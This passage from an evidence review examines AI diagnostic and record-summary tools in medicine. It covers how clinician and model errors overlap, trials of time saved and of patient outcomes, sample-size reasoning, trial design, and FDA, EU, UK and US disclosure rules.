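*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized evidence on diagnostic support comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. The studies above mostly fit that description.

| Study | Material |
|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues; Everett and colleagues | Written cases based on real patients |
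| Huang and colleagues | Case reports of real patients |
| Qazi and colleagues | Fictitious written cases |
| Chanda and colleagues | Exam-style questions |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Published cases with scans |
| Lopez and colleagues | Published hospital cases and simulated clinicians |
| Wu and colleagues | Questions from real electronic consultations |
| Small and colleagues | Full records of real admissions |

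Only the NYU residents had to search whole records. A doctor reading a written case can compare the model's advice with every available fact in a minute or two, but in a long record the fact that contradicts the advice may be several hundred notes back, so wrong advice is probably harder to catch. But a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and ask questions, which no participant in these studies could do.

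### What a second reader can add

How much a model reduces missed diagnoses depends on how the doctor responds to its suggestions and whether the two miss the same cases. Suppose a clinician misses the diagnosis in 100 of 1,000 cases and a model misses it in 150. If their errors are independent, the model also misses 15 of the clinician's 100 missed cases and gets the other 85 right. A clinician who accepts every correct suggestion and rejects every wrong one then misses only 15 cases, or 1.5%. But if the model misses every case that the clinician misses, the clinician still misses 10%.

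Real clinicians reject some good suggestions and accept some bad ones. Let a be the share of correct suggestions that a clinician accepts after making an error, and b the share of wrong suggestions that lead the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. With independent errors, the model is wrong in 135 of the 900 cases that the clinician got right, so

missed cases = 100 − 85a + 135b

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a was 0.643 and b was 0.354. Putting those values into the formula gives the last row of this table:

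| Share of cases missed | Independent errors | Model misses all the clinician's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 10% | 10% |
| With the model, perfect judgement | 1.5% | 10% |
| With the model, judgement as in the dermatology study | 9.3% | 11.8% |

Nearly all of the benefit disappears, even when errors are independent. The dermatology physicians gained far more because they were wrong more often. They were wrong in 215 of 736 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those. CORA was wrong in only 48 of the 521 decisions the physicians had got right. A clinician who is right 90% of the time has less to gain, especially from a model that makes more errors than the clinician. In this example, the model does more harm than good unless the clinician is at least 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct suggestion as a wrong one.

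### Measuring shared errors

It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. The versions failed together much more often than expected by chance. In breast screening, cancers that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. More encouragingly, in a study of 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another.

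A hospital could measure the overlap before it adopts a tool. In the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose, clinicians record their diagnosis and plan for each case without help. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against an agreed standard. The authors give an example with 1,000 cases, which works out as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
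|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Of the 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 95 and the model in 75. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (95 × 75 ÷ 1,000). Both are actually wrong in 15, so they fail on the same patients about twice as often as chance would predict. Two models with the same overall accuracy could have very different numbers in the bottom row.

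Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed a preset limit, such as 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This test needs a lot of data. At these error rates, a tool whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts establish the correct diagnosis in that many cases.

The ratio may also be the wrong measure. The model in the example fails on it, yet was right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians got wrong. A hospital would learn more by comparing those 80 cases, in which the model could correct a clinician, with the 60 in which it could mislead one who was right. The hospital should also count dangerous conditions separately, as the paper recommends, because one missed stroke matters more than several missed colds.

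The table shows only what the model could contribute, so the audit has to be repeated with clinicians using the model. We know of no published breakdown of this kind for a hospital's own cases.

### Which order to work in

Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own assessment before they see the model's. This preserves an independent opinion and provides the data for the audit. In Everett's trial, when physicians worked this way, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. They took about a minute longer per case than physicians who saw the model's answer first, but the difference could be due to chance.

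Answering before seeing the model's answer doesn't prevent false reliance. The dermatology physicians all did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

Everett's trial gives some support for showing physicians the model's answer first. Their overall scores were similar whether they saw it first or later, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model was usually right on the trial's six cases, so following it helped. Following it would help less if its advice were based on an outdated medication list. None of these trials compared showing the answer first with showing it later when the advice was deliberately wrong.

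A model can also look for weaknesses in the doctor's reasoning. Physicians who used Everett's tool, which did this, scored 82% to 85% on the cases where Goh's physicians had scored 76% with ordinary GPT-4. The critique may explain part of the difference, but Everett's participants also had more experience with chatbots, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the trials. No group in Everett's trial used the model without the critique, so the critique's separate effect is unknown.

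A doctor can combine these methods. The doctor writes down an assessment, and the software runs the model on the record without including that assessment. The doctor then compares the two and asks the model, in a separate request, for the strongest evidence against each. If the doctor wrote "heart failure" for the breathless man and the model ranked a clot first, the disagreement would give the doctor a reason to ask about his apixaban.

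## Testing whether the tools save time, improve diagnosis or help patients

Most trials of doctors working with a model ended when the doctor gave an answer, and no patient's treatment depended on it. A hospital choosing a tool also needs to know whether doctors finish sooner, whether their work is as good, whether they miss fewer diagnoses, and whether patients do better. Studies of tools that read health records have mostly measured time and the quality of the finished work, which are easier to measure than effects on diagnosis or patients' health.

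### Why one kind of success does not establish the next

A doctor who finishes a chart review four minutes early may spend that time with the patient, or may simply have checked less. An error-free form for a cancer meeting does not necessarily change anyone's diagnosis. A correct diagnosis helps the patient only if a treatment exists and the doctor would otherwise have reached the diagnosis too late.

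The benefit also shrinks from one step to the next. Suppose doctors miss 50 diagnoses among 1,000 patients, and in 20 of these cases the old notes contain the fact that would have revealed the disease. The tool finds that fact for 15 patients, doctors act on it for 10, and earlier treatment prevents serious harm in 3. Finding three-quarters of the useful facts therefore spares only 3 patients in 1,000 from serious harm. Any harm caused by the tool's wrong advice would reduce the net benefit.

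A tool that saves no time could still help patients, for example by finding an old diagnosis that nobody would have looked for.

### Time saved

The strongest evidence on whether these tools save time comes from Duke University's health system, whose innovation institute built a tool called Scout. It uses OpenAI models to answer questions about one patient's record and cites a source for each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

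Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout between September and December 2025 (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, 2026). Seven senior physicians each designed a task from their own specialty, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient, and chose ten patients' charts for it. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed one of the tasks for all ten of its patients, for a total of 200 cases.

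In the trial's crossover design, about half the participants used Scout for the first five patients and the ordinary record for the other five, and the rest did the reverse. A slow reader therefore adds time to both sides of the comparison, and getting faster with practice doesn't favor either.

The average time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a reduction of 37.6%. These are geometric means, which give less weight to very long cases. The times include writing the request and waiting for the response, and the researchers had asked participants to verify their work. Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but rated their own performance slightly lower. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because people feel surer of facts they have found themselves.

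This is a good result for gathering facts into a set format, but it is weaker evidence about an open-ended search for the cause of a symptom. Six of the 20 participants were transplant coordinators or other transplant staff, and the team that built Scout also ran the trial.

Two studies of summaries found smaller savings. In one, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians in Boston answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, alternating between the record alone and the record plus an AI summary. They averaged 10.30 minutes per patient without the summary and 9.45 with it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Practice mattered more, with the average time falling from 12.50 minutes on the first patient to 8.57 on the last.

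Physicians who took more of their answers from the summary did finish sooner. But they chose when to rely on it, and may have relied on it most when the answers were easy to find. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but the measured times don't confirm this.

Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, timed clinicians at NYU Langone Health who used an Epic tool running on GPT-4 during real clinic visits. Among the 17 with complete data, time spent reviewing the record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit in the three months before the tool arrived to 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, and six of the 17 took longer than before.

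The six slowest reviewers saved 49 seconds per visit, while the others saved one second. The tool may suit people who read a lot, or the difference may reflect regression to the mean, in which people with unusually high times in one period tend to have more ordinary times in the next, even if nothing has changed. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the two explanations.

| Study | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction |
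|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, structured tasks | 9.67 min | 6.03 min | 37.6% |
| Verma and colleagues, 19 questions | 10.30 min | 9.45 min | 8% (could be chance) |
| Silberlust and colleagues, clinic visits | 3 min 22 s | 3 min 4 s | 9% (could be chance) |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the variation in time saved. Scout's users had to collect scattered facts, which software does quickly. The NYU clinicians were already spending only about three minutes on each record, so there was little time to save. More than a fifth of all the NYU users said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. Skipping the notes saves time, but clinicians who do so may miss errors, such as one summary's false statement that a patient was not taking a blood thinner.

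*AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads* (Yesil, 2026) reports a 17% reduction in radiologists' evaluation time with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. A reduction of that size is believable, but the article doesn't identify the study, its design or the number of radiologists, so this is weak evidence.

The software's speed also matters. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* compares several models that summarize records for radiologists. GPT-4o mini took 12.7 seconds per summary and scored 62% for completeness, while GPT-5-mini took 221 seconds and scored 95.5%. A radiologist won't wait nearly four minutes for background, so a hospital would have to prepare the more complete summaries before anyone opens the scan.

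### What the saved minutes are worth

Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's chat tool saves Stanford $2.2 million a year in physicians' time. They multiply 100 daily users by three queries each and by an assumed ten minutes saved per query, and value the resulting 50 hours a day at $120 an hour. If each query saved 3.6 minutes, as each task did in the Scout trial, the estimate would fall to about $800,000. At 18 seconds, the saving per visit at NYU, it would be about $66,000. Fees for the models come to roughly $20,000 a year, but the hospital also pays the staff who maintain the tool.

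Saved time is also hard to use because, as Shah's team points out, it often comes in fragments too short for other work. A separate Stanford program that screens patients for transfer saves case managers about four hours of chart review a day, but this doesn't yield four full hours of additional work.

### Quality of the finished work

Saving time helps little if the work gets worse. In the Scout trial, a senior physician in each specialty scored every finished task from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing whether the participant had used Scout.

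Finding no significant difference between two sets of scores would not have been enough. A small trial can easily miss a real decline, so "no significant difference" may just mean that the trial was too small. A non-inferiority test asks a stricter question. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of quality they would accept. Afterwards they check whether the data rule out a larger loss. Gao and colleagues chose half a point, so Scout passed if

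lower end of the 95% confidence interval for (score with Scout − score without) > −0.5

A confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Scout passed on all three measures.

| | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

The interval for completeness is entirely above zero, which suggests that people using Scout left out less. Yeh and colleagues call this superior completeness, though the plan for the original trial did not include a test for superiority.

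The meaning of a pass depends on the margin. On the accuracy scale, an 8 means no clinically significant errors and a 7 means an error of moderate clinical relevance, so an average loss of half a point could mean one such error in every two pieces of work. The accuracy result rules out a loss that large but not a loss of 0.20, which could mean one piece of work in five dropping from 8 to 7, or one in 40 dropping from 8 to 0. An average score can't distinguish between these cases, and 100 pieces of work with Scout are too few to measure how often the most serious errors happen.

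In Boston, physicians' accuracy on the 19 questions was 86.7% when they had access to the summary and 88.1% when they didn't. The abstract gives a comparison more favorable to the summaries, 88.0% with them and 86.4% without, but it groups answers by whether the physician chose to use the summary. Physicians may have gone to the full record for the harder questions. They used the summary for only 27.6% of their answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. The comparison by access is fairer, but it can't establish that accuracy was equal because Verma and colleagues didn't set a margin for how small a difference would count as equal.

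Correcting a summary's errors can take as much effort as the summary saves. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which GPT-4o summarized records available only as PDF files. The summaries did not clearly reduce clinicians' mental effort, partly because clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%.

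### Checking Scout's automated error count

Gao's team also checked Scout for errors by running an adapted version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on one Scout output for each of the 70 charts. VeriFact flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 outputs.

People then checked all 187 claims in five of the outputs. The judge had passed 170 of them, all correctly. It had flagged the other 17, but the record supported 11 of those, and in several cases the judge had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. Of the remaining six, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and four were wrong, about 2% of all the claims checked. One kind of mistake was repeating an old finding that newer notes contradicted.

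So 65% of the flags were false alarms, but this share may not hold for the other outputs, because these five averaged 3.4 flags each, compared with 0.7 across all 70. The judge missed no errors in 170 claims it passed, but the true share of wrong claims among those it passes could still be nearly 2%. No one counted omissions in the outputs, which Gao and colleagues leave to future work.

An automated count can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, which is another reason not to compare Scout's 0.7 flags per output with ChatEHR's 2.33 unsupported claims per summary.

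### Correct diagnoses

None of these studies measured whether doctors using a record tool diagnosed more patients correctly. Scout's designers didn't intend it to diagnose, although during the pilot a model classified 567 of 6,641 user requests (9%) as involving clinical reasoning or decision support. Any effect of the tool on diagnosis would come through the facts it finds.

Randomized trials have measured diagnostic performance, but those by Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues, like the trial with planted errors, used written cases rather than whole records. Brodeur and colleagues used real emergency records, but the model's lists did not affect the patients' care.

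Sohn Lab's *Large Language Models Improve Clinical History Summarization for Radiology* reports a comparison involving 20 radiologists. Models used patients' notes to write the indication, the short explanation of why a patient needs a scan. The best models' indications received higher ratings for completeness and factual accuracy than those written by the referring clinicians. Such details can matter, since a radiologist who knows that a patient once had melanoma may look harder at a small spot on the liver. But ratings of the text don't show whether better indications lead radiologists to find more disease.

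Larger trials are under way. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a trial that randomly assigns outpatient physicians to receive Epic's summaries or work as usual. Its main outcome is how demanding the physicians say their work is, though it also explores time, productivity and patients' ratings of their care. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, the trial began in February 2026 with a target of 284 physicians and 90 days of use. Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* describes another randomized trial, which excludes clinicians who took part in an earlier pilot of Evidently, a commercial tool for asking questions about patient records.

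These trials will be much bigger than the Boston study. If they find that physicians feel less burdened, that would be a benefit, since record-keeping contributes to burnout. But physicians who feel less burdened could still miss findings such as the lump in the 68-year-old man's lung.

### What the biopsy case can show

The most striking evidence that a record tool can change a diagnosis is the lymph node case at Stanford, in which ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution. The account comes from one pilot user, whom Shah and colleagues quote in shortened form.

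The case shows more clearly than any benchmark score that a tool can find a decisive fact the people handling the case had not used. The pathologists also sought a specialist's opinion instead of simply adopting the old diagnosis.

This account can't show how often this happens. The pilot included about 3,000 chat sessions, and people remember and report successes like this one. Nobody reported how many similar searches found nothing, or how many turned up an incorrect old diagnosis that misled the pathologists. There was also no comparison with someone opening the outside records by hand or typing "carcinoma" into an ordinary search box, which might have found the same report. The account ends with the diagnosis, so we don't know whether the patient's treatment changed.

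Shah and colleagues say the value of the better care is nearly impossible to quantify. That is probably true for a single patient, but a hospital could measure the benefit across many. It could randomly assign all biopsies that remain unresolved after a set number of stains, half to a ChatEHR search and half to a ten-minute search by a person, and count how many in each group reach a confirmed diagnosis within a month.

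### A trial that followed patients in Kenya

One large trial measured what happened to patients in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya between April and July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors, to use the electronic medical record with or without help from a language model. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which combined several bad outcomes that experts judged case by case.

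Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the model, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The experts attributed no serious adverse events to the model.

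The difference in treatment failures was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval is wide. At a failure rate of 2.0%, it runs from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to nearly two more. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The totals also leave out 344 enrolled patients, more than the 196 who had a treatment failure, so the result could change if outcomes among the missing patients differed between the groups.

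This trial is the best evidence here on patients' health, but it is weak evidence about reviewing long records. The officers received help through the record system while treating people in primary care. The trial compared help with no help and did not vary how much of a patient's history the model received, so it can't show whether access to years of old notes made any difference. Two weeks is also too short for the effects of many diagnostic errors to appear. The 68-year-old man, for example, would probably feel no different two weeks after a doctor overlooked the lump in his lung.

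### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages slightly favor working without the model. They correspond to an odds ratio of 1.08, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favors the model. This can happen without any mistake if one group started with sicker patients. In this invented example, officers with the model see more of them:

| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
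| Sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 failed (3.0%) | 70 of 2,000 failed (3.5%) |
| Healthier patients | 16 of 2,000 failed (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 failed (1.0%) |
| All patients | 106 of 5,000 failed (2.1%) | 100 of 5,000 failed (2.0%) |

The model's group does better among both sicker and healthier patients, but worse overall because 60% of its patients are high-risk. Adjusting for risk compares patients with similar risk, and here it would give an odds ratio of about 0.84.

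Randomizing thousands of patients individually usually prevents such imbalances, but the Kenyan researchers randomized 103 officers rather than the 9,691 patients. If a few officers who work in busy clinics with very sick patients land in the same group, hundreds of high-risk patients end up in that group too. Adjustment can also change how much each officer affects the result. In the raw totals, an officer with 300 patients counts ten times as much as one with 30, while a statistical model that allows for differences between officers may weight them more evenly.

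The adjusted figure is usually fairer, as long as the researchers chose the adjustments before seeing the results. But when the adjustment changes the direction of a result, it is unwise to treat either figure as proof that the model helps or harms.

### How many patients a trial needs

Treatment failure was rare in Kenya, and rare outcomes require very large trials. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

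n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That is 21,600 patients in total, more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial enrolled. That trial had about 4,670 patients per group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the fall was larger, from 2.0% to about 1.3%.

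A trial needs even more patients if researchers randomize clinicians. Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. Researchers therefore have to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The Kenyan officers had about 91 patients each. Assuming ρ is 0.01, the design effect would be 1.9 and the trial would need about 20,500 patients per group.

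In the invented group of 1,000 patients described earlier, the tool prevented serious harm in three. If 2.0% of patients would otherwise suffer serious harm, the tool would lower that rate to 1.7%. A trial would need about 31,600 patients per group to detect this difference, even without clustering, so a trial at one hospital could miss a real benefit.

### A trial that would answer the question

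Missed diagnoses are more common than serious harm, so they are a more practical main outcome. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found diagnostic errors in 15% of patients. A trial needs about 2,030 patients per group to detect a fall from 15% to 12%, and a few large hospitals could recruit that many.

Trials should enroll patients with long records and no settled diagnosis, such as people admitted with an unexplained symptom and at least 100 earlier notes. If most patients had short records, the trial would mostly test the tool on people it can't help.

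Software could then randomly decide, for each patient, whether the tool is available. Randomizing patients avoids the design effect of randomizing clinicians, and it is reasonable here because doctors learn nothing about one patient's history from another patient's summary. The tool could still change how carefully doctors read records in general, so the researchers should log which notes doctors open in both groups. They should also keep the model, its instructions and the rules for loading the record fixed until the trial ends, because if the model changed halfway through, the results would average the effects of two different tools.

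The hardest part is deciding which diagnoses doctors missed. After six months, two clinicians who don't know the patient's group would read the whole record, including everything that happened since, and judge whether the evidence had supported an earlier diagnosis. Someone would first have to remove any AI-written text that reveals the group. The reviewers must search equally hard in both groups. If they relied on diagnoses the tool had identified, they would find more missed diagnoses in the group whose doctors used it, and that group's care would look worse even though it was better.

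Researchers should also count wrong diagnoses and the needless tests and treatments that followed. If they counted only missed diagnoses, a tool that suggested cancer for every patient would score well. The trial should record deaths, disability and unplanned returns to hospital as secondary outcomes. Researchers could later combine these results with those from other hospitals to have enough patients to detect rare harms.

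The trial would be more informative with a third group of doctors, who would get links to relevant passages in the old notes but no summary or suggested diagnoses. If they missed as few diagnoses as doctors with the full tool, most of the tool's benefit would come from helping doctors find the facts, and a hospital could get that benefit without the risk that a wrong suggestion misleads a doctor.

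## Approving a tool and monitoring it in use

A trial large enough to count missed diagnoses would take years, and hospitals are already using these tools. In the meantime, each hospital has to decide what a tool may do and then watch for signs that it decided wrongly. US regulators give hospitals limited help. Software that only summarises records probably falls outside medical device rules, and on December 28, 2026 the federal government will stop requiring vendors of certified record software to disclose how their predictive tools work.

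### What to decide before switching a tool on

Approving tasks makes more sense than approving tools, because the same technology can do well at one task and badly at another. Shah and colleagues report that Stanford found this in 2024. Most summaries in its ear, nose and throat pilot were usable, but only one in eight was usable in a second pilot, in which a model drafted summaries of nurses' shifts. A chat tool is harder to restrict to approved tasks, since users can type anything. Stanford used software to sort three months of requests to its chat tool, ChatEHR, into 849 kinds of task, and the team concluded that no set of published benchmarks can cover them all.

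Hospitals need their own test cases. For each automation (a fixed prompt that runs on a set part of the record), Stanford stores the patient's identifier, the portion of the record to load, the prompt and an answer clinicians have agreed on. A good set would include records likely to cause errors, such as one with an outdated medication list, one that contains another patient's diagnosis, and one where the key finding is in a scanned letter.

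The hospital also has to name the people who check the output and give them time to do it. The false diabetes entry in London showed that a rule requiring someone to review every document is not enough. Stanford gives clinicians access to ChatEHR only after they watch a training video, which stresses that they must verify the tool's answers. Of 114 survey respondents, 99 said the video had prepared them, but clinicians who feel prepared may still check too little.

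Shah's team notes that patients may expect a person to have verified anything that affects their care. Some places require disclosure by law. Since September 2025, practitioners in Texas have had to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record. For a tool that only summarises, a general notice may be enough, but it should explain how to report a mistake, because patients are often the ones who notice it.

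Data protection depends largely on where the text goes. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a tool at a Brussels university hospital that runs entirely on the hospital's own network. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open model, and retrieves passages from the record, hospital documents and medical literature. Stanford uses several companies' models inside its own secure cloud. In either case, the hospital has to keep some conversations to monitor a chat tool. These contain patient data, so it must decide who may read them and when to delete them.

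Someone needs the authority to switch the tool off, and the conditions for doing so should be written down before launch. By the time a problem appears, hundreds of clinicians may depend on the tool, which makes it tempting to explain the problem away.

### When the software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease, but Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet all four criteria:

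1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about the patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

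These criteria concern what the software is intended to do, not how well it works. They also cover only software for professionals, so a tool that gives patients a diagnosis remains a device. The guidance is not binding, and the government can bring excluded software back under device rules if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

On January 6, the FDA had replaced its 2022 guidance with a version that was itself superseded almost immediately. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions without a clear basis in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made the January changes without asking for public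 comment. The commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, though the January 6 document never specifically mentions AI.

### A summary tool and a diagnosis tool under the FDA's criteria

A tool that summarises the record of the invented 68-year-old man meets the first criterion if it reads the radiologist's report on his March scan, but not if it measures the lump in the image itself. Notes, medication lists and finished laboratory results should count as medical information.

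The third criterion is harder to apply to a plain summary, which contains no recommendation. That probably doesn't make the software a device, since software with no diagnostic or treatment purpose may not need the exclusion. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*, a website's account of the changes, also interprets the 2026 guidance as allowing software that produces summaries for a professional to review to count as non-device software. Links to the source notes would strengthen the case under the fourth criterion.

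A tool that ranks possible causes of the man's breathlessness clearly makes recommendations, so it needs to satisfy every criterion.

| Criterion | Tool that summarises the record | Tool that ranks diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met if it uses only text and finished results | Met on the same condition; not met if it interprets a heart tracing |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
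| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Makes none, so it may not need the exclusion | Met by a list of options; doubtful for a single answer or an emergency |
| 4. Basis open to review | Helped by links to source notes | Depends on whether the doctor can check the reasons in the time available |

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA says it will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that a tool still does not qualify if it names one option when others are also appropriate. A breathless patient nearly always has several possible diagnoses, so a tool that names only heart failure would be hard to defend.

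National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. It also finds the position on urgent decisions unclear, because the FDA removed most of the language that classified software for time-critical decisions as a device but left at least one such passage. A hospital that wants to use software to rank diagnoses in its emergency department should ask the vendor for the FDA's view in writing.

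The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The reasons a model gives for ranking heart failure first may not be what produced the ranking. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, GPT-5.4's answers rarely mentioned the false assertions planted in the questions, so a doctor who reviewed the stated reasons would usually have seen no sign of the assertions. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor review, so a tool might meet it even if its users accept most answers unchecked.

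A chat tool can fit both examples, because a user can ask for a summary and then type "what is causing this?" in the same box. When a product has several functions, the FDA assesses the device functions even if the others are exempt. If a vendor describes its product as a summary tool but promotes it for diagnosis, the product could therefore have one function that needs FDA review.

The agency is still working out its approach to generative AI and has published a discussion paper. A telehealth group replied in October, asking for manufacturer accountability and predetermined change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Under such a plan, a company gets advance approval for specified kinds of updates, which would suit products whose underlying model changes several times a year.

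### The rules in the EU and the UK

The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's fourth criterion. Under its Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since May 26, 2021, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, prediction or treatment, even if a doctor can review the basis for its output. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess products in all three classes.

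The diagnosis tool is therefore a device in the EU, probably in a high risk class, since a missed clot can kill. The summary tool's status is less clear. Software that only does simple search and storage isn't a device, but this tool also chooses which findings a cardiologist should read. Hospitals that build their own tools can use an exemption with separate conditions. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, adds duties for AI in devices that need outside assessment, but these do not start before August 2027.

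Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law and have been in force since June 13 of that year. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The diagnosis tool is also a device in Great Britain, but software of this kind can fall into class I, the lowest class, for which manufacturers declare their own compliance. Since June 16, 2025, manufacturers have also had stricter duties to monitor devices in use. The British position on summaries looks tougher than the American one, because NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats products that summarise with generative AI as likely to be medical devices.

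### The US rule that removes AI disclosures

Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the standards for certified record software in the US, has required that software to let users see 31 facts about any predictive tool it includes. This list, often called a model card, covers who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. ONC has also required developers to manage the tool's risks.

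The duty applied to tools that vendors supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes a broad definition, which covers any tool that learns from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A language model's summary arguably counts as analysis under this definition.

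ONC's new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents the rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers and encourage competition. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it cuts 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven. The original proposal would have cut 34. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, the rule ends federal oversight of how vendors watch for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change.

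ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI when it proposed the rule. The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, so they don't show what the AI disclosures cost.

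A large majority of public comments on the disclosures opposed removing them. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This seems right, and it answers ONC's first reason for removing them without contradicting it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as the only federal check on them. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of ONC's changes, but its statement doesn't mention the AI disclosures.

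Epic announced on October 30 that it would keep giving customers AI transparency documents and evaluation tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends*. This is good for the large share of US hospitals that use Epic, but the commitment is voluntary, so Epic can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind other vendors. Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 items into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update.

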